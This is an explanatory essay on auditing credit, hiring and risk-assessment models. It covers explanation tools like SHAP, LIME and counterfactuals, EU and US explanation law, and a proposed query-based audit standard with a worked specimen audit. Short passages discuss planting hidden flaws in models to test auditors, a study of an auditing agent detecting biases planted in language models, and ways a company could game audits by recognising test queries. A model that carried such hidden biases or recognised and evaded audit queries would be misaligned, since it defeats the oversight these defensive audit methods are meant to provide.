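This is good evidence against assuming that a clear model makes human oversight work. If a bank says that its staff will catch the model's errors, the auditor should test the staff with cases that the model gets wrong. The findings also suggest that it could help to flag unusual cases and to ask staff for their own judgement before they see the model's output, both of which are inexpensive.

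The study is much weaker evidence against using clear models in audits, because its participants priced one apartment at a time, whereas an auditor looks for the cases in which a model fails. The researchers looked for such cases by reading the coefficients. They noticed that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

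### Which claims can reading settle?

The four-line rule list for Broward County shows how far an auditor can get by reading alone:

| Claim | What reading the list shows | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use race directly | True | Nothing |
| It doesn't use sex | False, because of the first rule | Nothing |
| An extra prior offence never changes a "yes" to a "no" | True for every possible defendant | Nothing |
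| It contains no hidden trigger | True | Evidence that the court uses this list |
| False positive rates are similar across racial groups | Very little | Each defendant's race and later charges |
| It is still accurate today | Nothing | Recent outcomes |

Queries alone could settle the third and fourth claims only by covering every combination of inputs, but reading four lines takes a minute.

The claim about racial groups can't be checked from the rules alone. In one version of the experiment, CORELS could use race, but none of its optimal lists did. Yet the rule lists, like COMPAS, had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. A reader might suspect from the rules that these differences would affect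 the false positive rates, but only the records show how large the gap in those rates is. With the records, the auditor can calculate how many of the false positives come from each rule, and how the gap and the accuracy would change if the third rule required five prior offences instead of four. She can't determine from the list whether the remaining gap is acceptable or whether the records reflect differences in policing.

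The auditor also needs to query the live system to confirm that it uses the list she read. She can work out the list's answers for 299 randomly chosen cases and submit the same cases to the system. If every answer matches, she can exclude a mismatch rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, provided the system treats her queries like real cases. If any answer differs, the system isn't simply applying the list.

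## What do current laws and standards require by way of explanation?

Laws in the EU and the US can require a company that uses a black-box system to explain a decision to the person affected, and to provide evidence about the system to a regulator or auditor. The affected person needs a short explanation that she can act on. This may be of little use to a regulator or auditor, who needs data, documents or access to the system.

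### A refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Europe's leading ruling on explanations concerns an Austrian customer known as CK. A phone operator refused her a contract that cost 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached this result.

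The agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. A Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to tell her.

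In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the subject of an automated credit assessment, had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the credit agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency must provide the explanation even if the calculation is complex. The Court based these requirements on the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision.

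### Would a counterfactual or an attribution be enough?

The ruling does not name any explanation tool, but one paragraph comes close to describing a counterfactual. The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This supports Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly to give people useful explanations under the GDPR.

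However, the Court left the decision to the national court, and explaining "how far a change would have led to a different result" may require more than one altered case. If the lender with two yes-or-no inputs gave a refused applicant a single counterfactual, the applicant would learn that he would have received the loan with low debts, but not that the lender had used his income. A better answer would be: "We used your income and your debts. With low debts you would have received the loan. A lower income would not have changed the decision." An auditor could check each of the last two statements with one query.

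SHAP values alone seem to fit the ruling less well. The applicant would learn from them that the lender used both inputs and that his debts counted most against him. But he would probably misread the +2.5 for income, and an explanation that people predictably misread is hard to call intelligible.

The words "actually applied" also matter for LIME, because a surrogate can be wrong about the refusal it explains, as the equal-weight one was. The wording therefore implies that explanations must meet some standard of fidelity, though the Court didn't say how to measure fidelity or how much error is acceptable.

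### Who checks that the explanation is true?

After the phone company refused CK for poor credit, the agency sent her a good score, so she had good reason to doubt what it told her. The Court held that the agency must explain the difference between the two results.

The Vienna court had wanted her to be able to check the agency's account herself. Its expert proposed that she receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have searched this list for people with similar data but different scores, much as a consumer group could by pooling its members' explanations.

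The Court limited her right to this information. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

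A company's claim that its model is secret therefore doesn't settle what it must disclose. But if the customer receives only part of the information, she has to rely on someone else to check the rest. The authority is well placed to do this because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks and binds its staff to secrecy. It could ask for the formula, rerun CK's case and compare the result with the explanation. Authorities may not have the staff and expertise to do this regularly.

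The right under Article 15(1)(h) is also limited mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the same court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

The GDPR could change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) gives the same status as of 13 August 2026.

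### Did the AI Act's right to an explanation move?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of the decisions that the GDPR does not cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee makes the final choice. High-risk uses include screening job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

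It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement, as worded, does not include Article 86. It applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 was already due to apply from 2 August 2026 before the amendment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on that date.

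But the right probably has little practical effect yet. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two obstacles:

- Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.
- Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

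Every credit model in use in October 2026 predates December 2027, so the second obstacle seems to exclude all of them for now. A bank that never significantly changes its model might never come under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not significantly changed. A court could read these provisions more generously, but a refused applicant who relies on Article 86 today should expect the bank to raise both obstacles.

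Whether a system counts as high-risk is open to some argument. Kowalski explains that a provider may decide its system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people, a group that should include most credit scoring systems. The Commission's draft guidelines would also treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence a decision about a person. An employer that used one model to extract facts from CVs and another to rank the candidates then couldn't avoid the rules by assessing each model separately. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

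Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual would fully satisfy Article 86, because both describe only the model. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a low score, and a bank employee refuses the loan after also reading the applicant's payslips. SHAP could divide the score between income and debts, but the bank would have to explain how the employee used the score and what the payslips added. SHAP might help the bank explain the "main elements of the decision", although a single local explanation may reveal very little about how the model treats similar people.

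### Explanations for the organisation that uses the system

Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. The supplier must provide instructions that include:

- the system's accuracy, and how the supplier measured it
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- where applicable, any capabilities it has to provide information relevant to explaining its output
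- where applicable, information that helps the user interpret the output

These duties start in December 2027 for credit and hiring. A supplier could meet part of them by building SHAP into its software, but the article doesn't name SHAP or any other tool. The words "where applicable" may also allow a supplier to say that its system has no capability for explaining its output. The supplier must declare how accurate the system's predictions are, but doesn't have to declare how accurate its explanations are.

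Under Article 14, the staff who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. These aims can conflict. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its obvious mistakes. A bank that gives its staff SHAP plots should therefore test whether the plots help them notice errors.

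### What regulators can demand

The AI Act gives regulators much stronger rights than it gives customers. For a bank's credit model, the regulator is normally the national financial supervisor. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act provides for several levels of access to high-risk systems:

| What the authority wants | When it may have it |
|---|---|
| Documentation and the data used for training and testing | When relevant and necessary for its tasks |
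| Automatically recorded logs | On a reasoned request, if the supplier controls them |
| Tests of the system | When a body that protects fundamental rights finds the documents insufficient and asks for tests |
| Source code | Only if it is necessary for assessing the system and other checks have failed or proved insufficient |

This order is broadly sensible for auditors. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need data and documents as well as access to the model. Tests of the system would let them check group outcomes directly. The wording on source code fits older software better than machine learning. A neural network's code may be a few hundred lines that reveal nothing about its decisions. Those depend on the weights, which this provision doesn't mention.

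The minimum period for keeping logs also seems too short for disputes. Suppliers must keep documentation for ten years, but logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. CK's case was still open more than five years after the Austrian ruling of 2019. By then, an auditor might have no record of the system's inputs and outputs.

The EU's AI Office has further powers over systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a CV screener sold by the company that made its language model. It can order a company to provide access to the system and explanations relating to it, and it can appoint independent auditors. The financial supervisor still oversees a bank's own systems.

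Companies have more reason to be truthful with national authorities than with a customer who can't check their answers. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The list of fines for breaching other duties doesn't include Article 86, so the penalty for a bank that gives a customer a poor explanation would depend on national law.

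None of this gives a newsroom, consumer group or university researcher a right to audit a system. They can complain to the authority, which must take complaints into account. A customer can also use her own rights under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The US required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before LIME and SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant can obtain a statement of the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But according to the regulation's official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable as a reason, whereas the EU ruling seems to require more.

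The commentary comes unusually close to specifying a feature attribution method. When a lender refuses credit based on a credit score, it may choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

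For a model that simply adds up points for each factor, these differences are SHAP values, and the two averages are two choices of baseline. They can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Take the lender that scores 2 × income − debts, in thousands of dollars, and requires 50 points. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 40:

| Compared with | Average income and debts | Points lost on income | Points lost on debts | Main reason |
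|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 and 22 | 20 | None (2 gained) | Income |
| Applicants who barely passed | 32 and 12 | 4 | 8 | Debts |

Either answer would comply with the commentary, so the lender has a choice that the applicant never sees. The commentary does limit cherry-picking by barring the lender from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason. A counterfactual fits this duty less well, because the smallest change that would get an applicant approved may involve a factor that took few points off his score.

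The commentary's methods are also hard to apply when inputs interact, since a factor then has no fixed number of points. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and can't excuse themselves by saying that they don't understand their own model. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

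The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circulars are guidance, so it can withdraw them more easily than a regulation. Doing so would remove its clearest statement about tools like LIME and SHAP, but lenders would still have to give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them.

### An audit law that asks for no explanation

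New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compare how an automated hiring tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities before an employer uses it. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of white men, the highest rate, and 30% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.75.

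The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It doesn't have to tell a candidate why the tool rejected her, so an attribution or counterfactual would be irrelevant to complying with the law.

This is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend, testing the decisions and ignoring the explanations. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. It also gives candidates who want to contest a rejection nothing specific to dispute.

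### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

Daniel Vale, Ali El-Sharif and Muhammed Ali considered whether post-hoc tools could supply evidence under EU discrimination law in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (2022). They compared the tools' output with the legal definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, and concluded that the tools can't guarantee the insights they offer. They accepted that such insights are often useful, but argued that explanations shouldn't be the only way to ensure that important decisions are fair.

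If a bank defends itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that its SHAP value for gender is zero for every applicant, it has not answered the claim, because a court needs to compare outcomes between groups.

The unreliability of explanation tools matters less when a claimant uses an explanation against a company. Under the EU equality directives, she only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that it did not discriminate. An explanation can count among those facts even if the tool that produced it is sometimes wrong. If a bank's own counterfactual explanation indicates that a woman would have received the loan as a man, she has a strong start to her case.

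The courts have also held a lack of transparency against the party responsible for it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a woman shows such a gap across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory. By analogy, a claimant might win a case over a black-box system without any explanation of it, if she has the group averages. An individual customer rarely has them, so the auditor's evidence may matter more to her case than the explanation she receives.

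### Standards and advice from supervisors

Published standards discuss explanation tools in more detail than the laws do, but they are voluntary. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US standards agency NIST proposes that a system should:

1. give evidence or reasons for its outputs
2. make them understandable to the intended audience
3. make sure that they correctly reflect how it reached the output
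4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is sufficiently confident

NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a bank could make accurate decisions but explain them wrongly. NIST's report describes LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but doesn't require any of them or set a minimum accuracy for explanations.

The international specification *ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025) describes methods for explaining machine learning models and matches them to the objectives of different groups, such as developers and users. It helps an organisation choose a method but doesn't certify that the resulting explanation is true. A company that cites it in an audit has shown only that it followed a recognised process.

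*Managing explanations*, a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper by Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio, Fernando Restoy and Jeffery Yong, is more sceptical about the tools, noting that existing explanation techniques, including SHAP and LIME, have significant limitations. It suggests that bank supervisors could still accept some models that are hard to explain if these perform better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the safeguards could include limits on where the bank uses them, or a floor on the calculated capital. A floor limits the damage from a faulty model whether or not anyone can explain it. This approach seems realistic for capital, but it has no obvious equivalent for a customer who suspects discrimination.

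Few of these texts name a tool, and the numbers that they do require concern the system's results:

| Text | Tools or methods it names | Number it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | None, though the Court's ruling describes something like a counterfactual | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | None | The system's accuracy, with no general minimum |
| Regulation B and its commentary | Two ways of comparing points with an average | None for the accuracy of the reasons |
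| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios | The ratios, with no pass mark |
| NIST's four principles | LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, as examples | None |

A company can therefore comply with any of these texts without measuring how often its explanations are wrong. The 2022 circular on credit comes closest to requiring this measurement, but it doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate.

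## What would an audit standard based on these tools have to specify?

These laws don't require anyone to measure how often explanations are wrong, so an audit standard would have to. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards. This definition doesn't require transparency, so even a closed model can be auditable if a standard for evaluating it exists.

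### Why build on queries?

A standard built on queries could cover one lender's decision tree and another's neural network without exposing either company's trade secrets. A second auditor could repeat the work by submitting the same inputs. Cen and Alur compare this kind of access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Explanation tools also produce claims that are easy to check. If SHAP ranks debts as the main reason for a refusal, the auditor can resubmit the application with lower debts and see whether the decision changes.

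Some of the proposals come from accounting. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in auditing* (Zhang, Cho and Vasarhelyi, 2022) discusses how explanation tools could meet the profession's standards for audit documentation and evidence, and demonstrates LIME and SHAP on a model that estimates the risk of material misstatement in a company's accounts. However, financial auditors use this model in their own work, so they have little reason to hide how it behaves. Even in this setting, *Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) lists verifying explanations and variation between techniques among the obstacles.

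Damen, Wiersma and colleagues wrote *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* (2025) for auditors who check their own company's AI systems. They say "it depends" whether explanation tools can help a company comply with the AI Act. They suggest that an auditor may need to add an explanation tool if the system has none. She could report the results under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance.

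*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a four-step procedure: agree on the scope, collect the company's documents, verify the evidence and publish a report. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that an audit system must define access rights, corrective actions and levels of disclosure. A standard for explanation tools would also have to specify nine details, from the wording of the claim to how the auditor confirms her findings.

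### The claim and the model

The auditor should write down the claim before she sees any results, including the model version, the population and the highest acceptable failure rate. Otherwise she could report whichever result turned out well. New York's rules for hiring tools leave the claim vague. According to Cen and Alur, the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. To test the wording of a claim, two auditors could separately write out the calculation it requires and compare their versions.

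The claim should also state what counts as a complete application, because a reason that holds for an incomplete application may not hold for the complete one. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan because of stable income and low debt, reverses the decision when it learns of a recent default, and approves the loan again after verifying a guarantor.

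Testing many claims makes it more likely that a false one passes by chance. If 20 claims are false and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the 5% among the claims, but must then test more cases for each.

The auditor must also show that she audited the model customers face, because the company could give her a less flawed version. One way to check is to ask a random sample of 299 customers for the decisions they received, then resubmit their applications to the model she was given. If all the decisions match, she can exclude a mismatch rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Financial auditors also rely on evidence from independent sources, which is less open to error or manipulation than evidence from one source (*Frontiers in FinTech*, 2026). A cryptographic proof that the two models are the same would be stronger,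 if the company can produce one.

### Inputs and query budget

If the company chooses the test cases, it can leave out those likely to reveal problems. New York's rules allow an audit to exclude particular periods of historical data, as long as the public summary discloses this. A stricter standard would have the auditor draw cases at random from the full log of applications. The auditor could check that the log is complete by comparing the number of applications in it with a total the company has reported elsewhere.

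The minimum number of queries depends on the claim and can be calculated with the formula for clean tests. Fixing the number of queries in advance prevents the company from cutting the auditor off early and the auditor from stopping as soon as the results look good. Comparing the planned number with the interface's log is a simple way to check that the audit followed the plan.

Cen and Alur note that an auditor can detect more violations if she chooses each query based on the previous answers. But the formula assumes random cases, so she needs a random sample to measure a failure rate. She can choose other queries freely when searching for faults.

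### Tools and settings

Before querying the system, the auditor should give a third party a file listing the tools, their versions, the baseline distribution and all other settings. This prevents anyone from trying several configurations and reporting only the most convenient one. A second auditor can then repeat the audit with the same settings and check that the results agree, apart from sampling noise.

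*Rule of Thumb* (2026) shows how a company could dispute an audit if the auditor hadn't deposited the settings in advance. In an audit of Amazon's recommendation system based on scraped data, replacing one mimic model with a default random forest changed which inputs seemed important, so Amazon could blame any unwelcome result on the choice of mimic. Depositing the settings in advance shows that the auditor didn't choose the mimic for its result, though it doesn't show that the mimic was the right choice.

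Liu and Yang's stroke experiment suggests that committing to an audit plan in advance is practical, but that the plan needs room for corrections. They set their plan and judging rules before training any model, then amended seven points before the first audit. They made one of these amendments after their own search program found none of the planted subgroups in a trial. They also disclosed two comparisons that they computed late. A standard could allow such changes if the auditor dates and publishes them.

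### Fidelity and stability

A standard should set a minimum fidelity for each group that matters as well as for the whole sample, because a surrogate can fit the common cases well and still be wrong about everyone in a small group. The auditor can measure fidelity on applications she did not use to fit the surrogate.

The standard also has to fix the formula. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a protocol that combines stability and fidelity into one Trust Score. They tested it on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 inputs. To measure fidelity, they replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with their average values and compute

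1 − |f(x) − f(x′)| / |f(x)|,

where x′ is the altered case. The paper describes a value near 1 as a sign that the removal noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't move. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9. If removing the top inputs lowers it to 0.1, the explanation has found inputs that matter, yet it scores only 0.11. An explanation that names irrelevant inputs scores a perfect 1.

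For the neural network, reversing the fidelity part of the Trust Score so that it matches its description changes which tool scores higher. LIME drops from 0.81 to about 0.43, and SHAP from 0.73 to about 0.47. Auditors could catch such mistakes if the standard required them to score a deliberately wrong explanation as well.

An auditor can test stability by explaining the same cases twice with new random draws, which helps her avoid mistaking sampling noise for a feature of the model. But an explanation can also be stable because it is empty. In the Madagascar study, SHAP gave every input a value of zero in some cases where a boosted-tree model was almost certain, yet that combination of tool and model had the study's highest stability score, 0.978. A standard should therefore set separate minimums for stability and fidelity, because in an average, a high score on one can hide a failure on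 the other.

Ralinirina and colleagues measured stability by adding a little noise to the inputs. The results are harder to interpret than those from repeating the same case, because a good explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes.

### Planted flaws and confirmation

A clean report means little if the auditor's methods rarely find faults. A standard could require her to try her whole procedure on a set of models, some with planted flaws, without knowing which ones have them. The organiser of such a test doesn't need access to the models' weights. Liu and Yang planted each flaw in a layer between the auditor and the model, and this layer altered some of the model's answers. Before the first run, they discovered that error messages exposed the layer, so the organiser also has to check that it is hidden from the auditor.

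If the auditor finds all 14 planted flaws, she can claim a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. If she misses one, she needs to find 21 of 22 to support the same claim.

An auditor's detection rate on planted flaws applies only to similar flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested how well an auditing agent could find biases planted in language models. With black-box tools, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who had practised only on models like these would overestimate her chances of finding a bias that a model's written reasoning did not mention.

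Finally, the standard should require the auditor to confirm each finding with direct queries on new cases before reporting it. This keeps out false alarms, which were common in the stroke experiment. The auditor restates each finding as a prediction, such as "removing the debts raises the score by at least five points for 90% of refused applicants under 25", and counts how often it holds.

Confirming an explanation with direct queries to the model also answers an objection in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026). The paper argues that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. That is true of an unconfirmed explanation, but once the queries reproduce the effect, the company would have to dispute its own model's outputs to contest the finding.

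### A specimen audit

Suppose the lender now uses 25 inputs, including gender, and received 60,000 applications last year. Each refusal letter names one change that would have led to approval. The auditor tests two claims:

- **Gender claim:** changing only the recorded gender changes fewer than 0.1% of decisions.
- **Letter claim:** fewer than 1% of refusal letters name a change that would not have led to approval.

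She allows each claim a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, so she needs 3,688 pairs of applications and 368 letters with no failures. She also searches for other faults with a surrogate and SHAP. All the thresholds and results here are illustrative:

| Item | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | No failures in 3,688 gender pairs or 368 letters | No gender failures; 9 letters wrong |
| Deployed model | 299 customers' decisions match on resubmission | All match |
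| Inputs | Auditor draws from the full log | Log agrees with the total reported to the financial supervisor |
| Query budget | 18,000 for the tests and 30.3 million for the search | Within budget |
| Tools and settings | Surrogate with curves and pairs; Kernel SHAP with 500 sets and 100 baseline applicants; file deposited in advance | No changes |
| Fidelity | R² of at least 0.95 overall and 0.90 in each named group | 0.97 overall; 0.82 for the self-employed |
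| Stability | Same top input in both runs for at least 19 of 20 refusals | 20 of 20 |
| Planted flaws | All 14 found, each lowering scores by 10 points for 5% to 25% of applicants | 14 of 14 |
| Confirmation | Every reported finding holds on new cases | 3 of 5 hold; the other 2 dropped |

The search needs far more queries than the tests. SHAP takes 50,000 queries per explanation, so explaining 20 refusals twice takes 2 million. The surrogate takes another 20,000, and the auditor has to repeat the search on the 14 flawed copies. If the lender's interface answers 100 queries a second, the search takes three and a half days, including the repeats, compared with three minutes for the tests.

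The letter claim fails. The auditor also can't use the surrogate to describe self-employed applicants, because its fidelity for them is too low. If they make up 5% of applicants, about 184 of the gender pairs come from them, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 2% in that group but not one of 0.1%.

The auditor could sign this statement: "With 97.5% confidence, changing only the recorded gender would change this model version's decision on fewer than 0.1% of last year's applications."

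The evidence would not support the claim that the lender's model treats men and women fairly. The gender pairs leave proxies for gender unchanged, the auditor did not compare approval rates, and both the tests and the search could have missed a rare trigger.

### Could companies optimise for the test?

A company that knows the standard will build its model to pass, which is partly the purpose of a standard. If the lender removes gender from its model to pass the gender test, the model stops using gender directly. But it may rely more on proxies, so the standard should also require a claim about approval rates.

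The company could also retry until it passes by chance. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly at the limit and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. With a fresh sample each time, the company has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A public register of all attempts, including failures, would expose the retries. Reusing the old sample would be worse, because the company could correct just those cases.

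A more determined company could recognise two inputs that differ only in gender and return the same answer for both. The auditor can make this harder by submitting them at different times and through ordinary customer accounts. To rule it out, she would need proof that every answer came from one committed model.

### False assurance

Passing an audit may persuade people that a model is safer than the evidence shows. Suppose one lender in five has a serious hidden flaw, and half of these flaws resemble the ones planted to test the auditor. An auditor who finds 80% of the flaws that resemble planted ones and none of the others will find 40% of all the flaws. If the auditor searches a lender's model and finds nothing, the chance that the lender has a serious flaw falls only from 20% to 13%.

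*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of early audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which found that audit reports can remain weak when the criteria and tests are underspecified. Damen and colleagues warn that explanations can create a false sense of reliability, so errors go unnoticed.

The best reply seems to be to restrict what a certificate may claim. It could state the exact claim, the detection rate and what the auditor didn't test, with no overall grade. It should also lapse when the model changes. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, requires documentation of every criterion that the system doesn't fully meet. In the specimen audit, this rule would keep the nine wrong letters and the poor fidelity for the self-employed in the report. Some readers will still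 see only the word "certified", whatever else the certificate says.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

No theorem determines whether the limit should be 0.1% or 0.5%. Financial auditors have the same problem and handle it by setting a materiality level, the size at which an error starts to matter. *Frontiers in FinTech* notes that one US standard requires auditors to base this level on what users of the accounts need to know.

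For the lender, a 0.1% limit means up to 60 applicants a year whose decision depends on their recorded gender. A regulator can debate whether 60 is tolerable, and should set the limit before the audit rather than leave it to the lender. An R² threshold of 0.95 is harder to defend because it doesn't correspond to any number of people. The standard could instead limit the share of decisions that the surrogate gets wrong. Publishing the measured values would let readers apply stricter limits.

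### Should higher stakes require more access?

A single rule for all systems would be either too weak for courts or too expensive for minor uses. A tiered rule could look like this:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse, such as a poor film recommendation | Query access |
| A lost loan or job interview | Query access, records of outcomes, documentation and internal test results |
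| Loss of liberty or serious harm to health | All of these, plus an interpretable model, or access to the weights and evidence that no interpretable model performs as well |

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, give a reason not to require interpretable models everywhere. They show that when a regulator can learn only a limited amount about a company's model, restricting the company to fully transparent models is inefficient if the company's aims differ only moderately from the regulator's and the best model is complex enough. In their application to consumer lending, complex models regulated with targeted explanation tools outperformed simple transparent ones. In their theory, tools that target the source of the conflict between the company's and regulator's aims, such as racial disparities, work better than tools that describe a model's average behaviour.

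This supports starting with a specific claim and using the middle tier for lenders. It is a weaker argument against the top tier, where a company may gain a great deal from hiding a fault, or where a simple model may predict just as well, as one did for the Broward County defendants.

The tier should set only the minimum access, because what an auditor needs also depends on the claim. Checking a claim that training records are biased requires those records, even when the stakes are low. The regulator should assign the tier, because companies will argue that their systems belong in a lower one. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) recommends a list of explainability assessments for each high-risk scenario, which would leave less room for such arguments.

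For the lender, the middle tier would add repayment records. If one of the three confirmed findings was that applicants under 25 with no credit history lose eight points, the auditor could use those records to check whether these applicants default more often.
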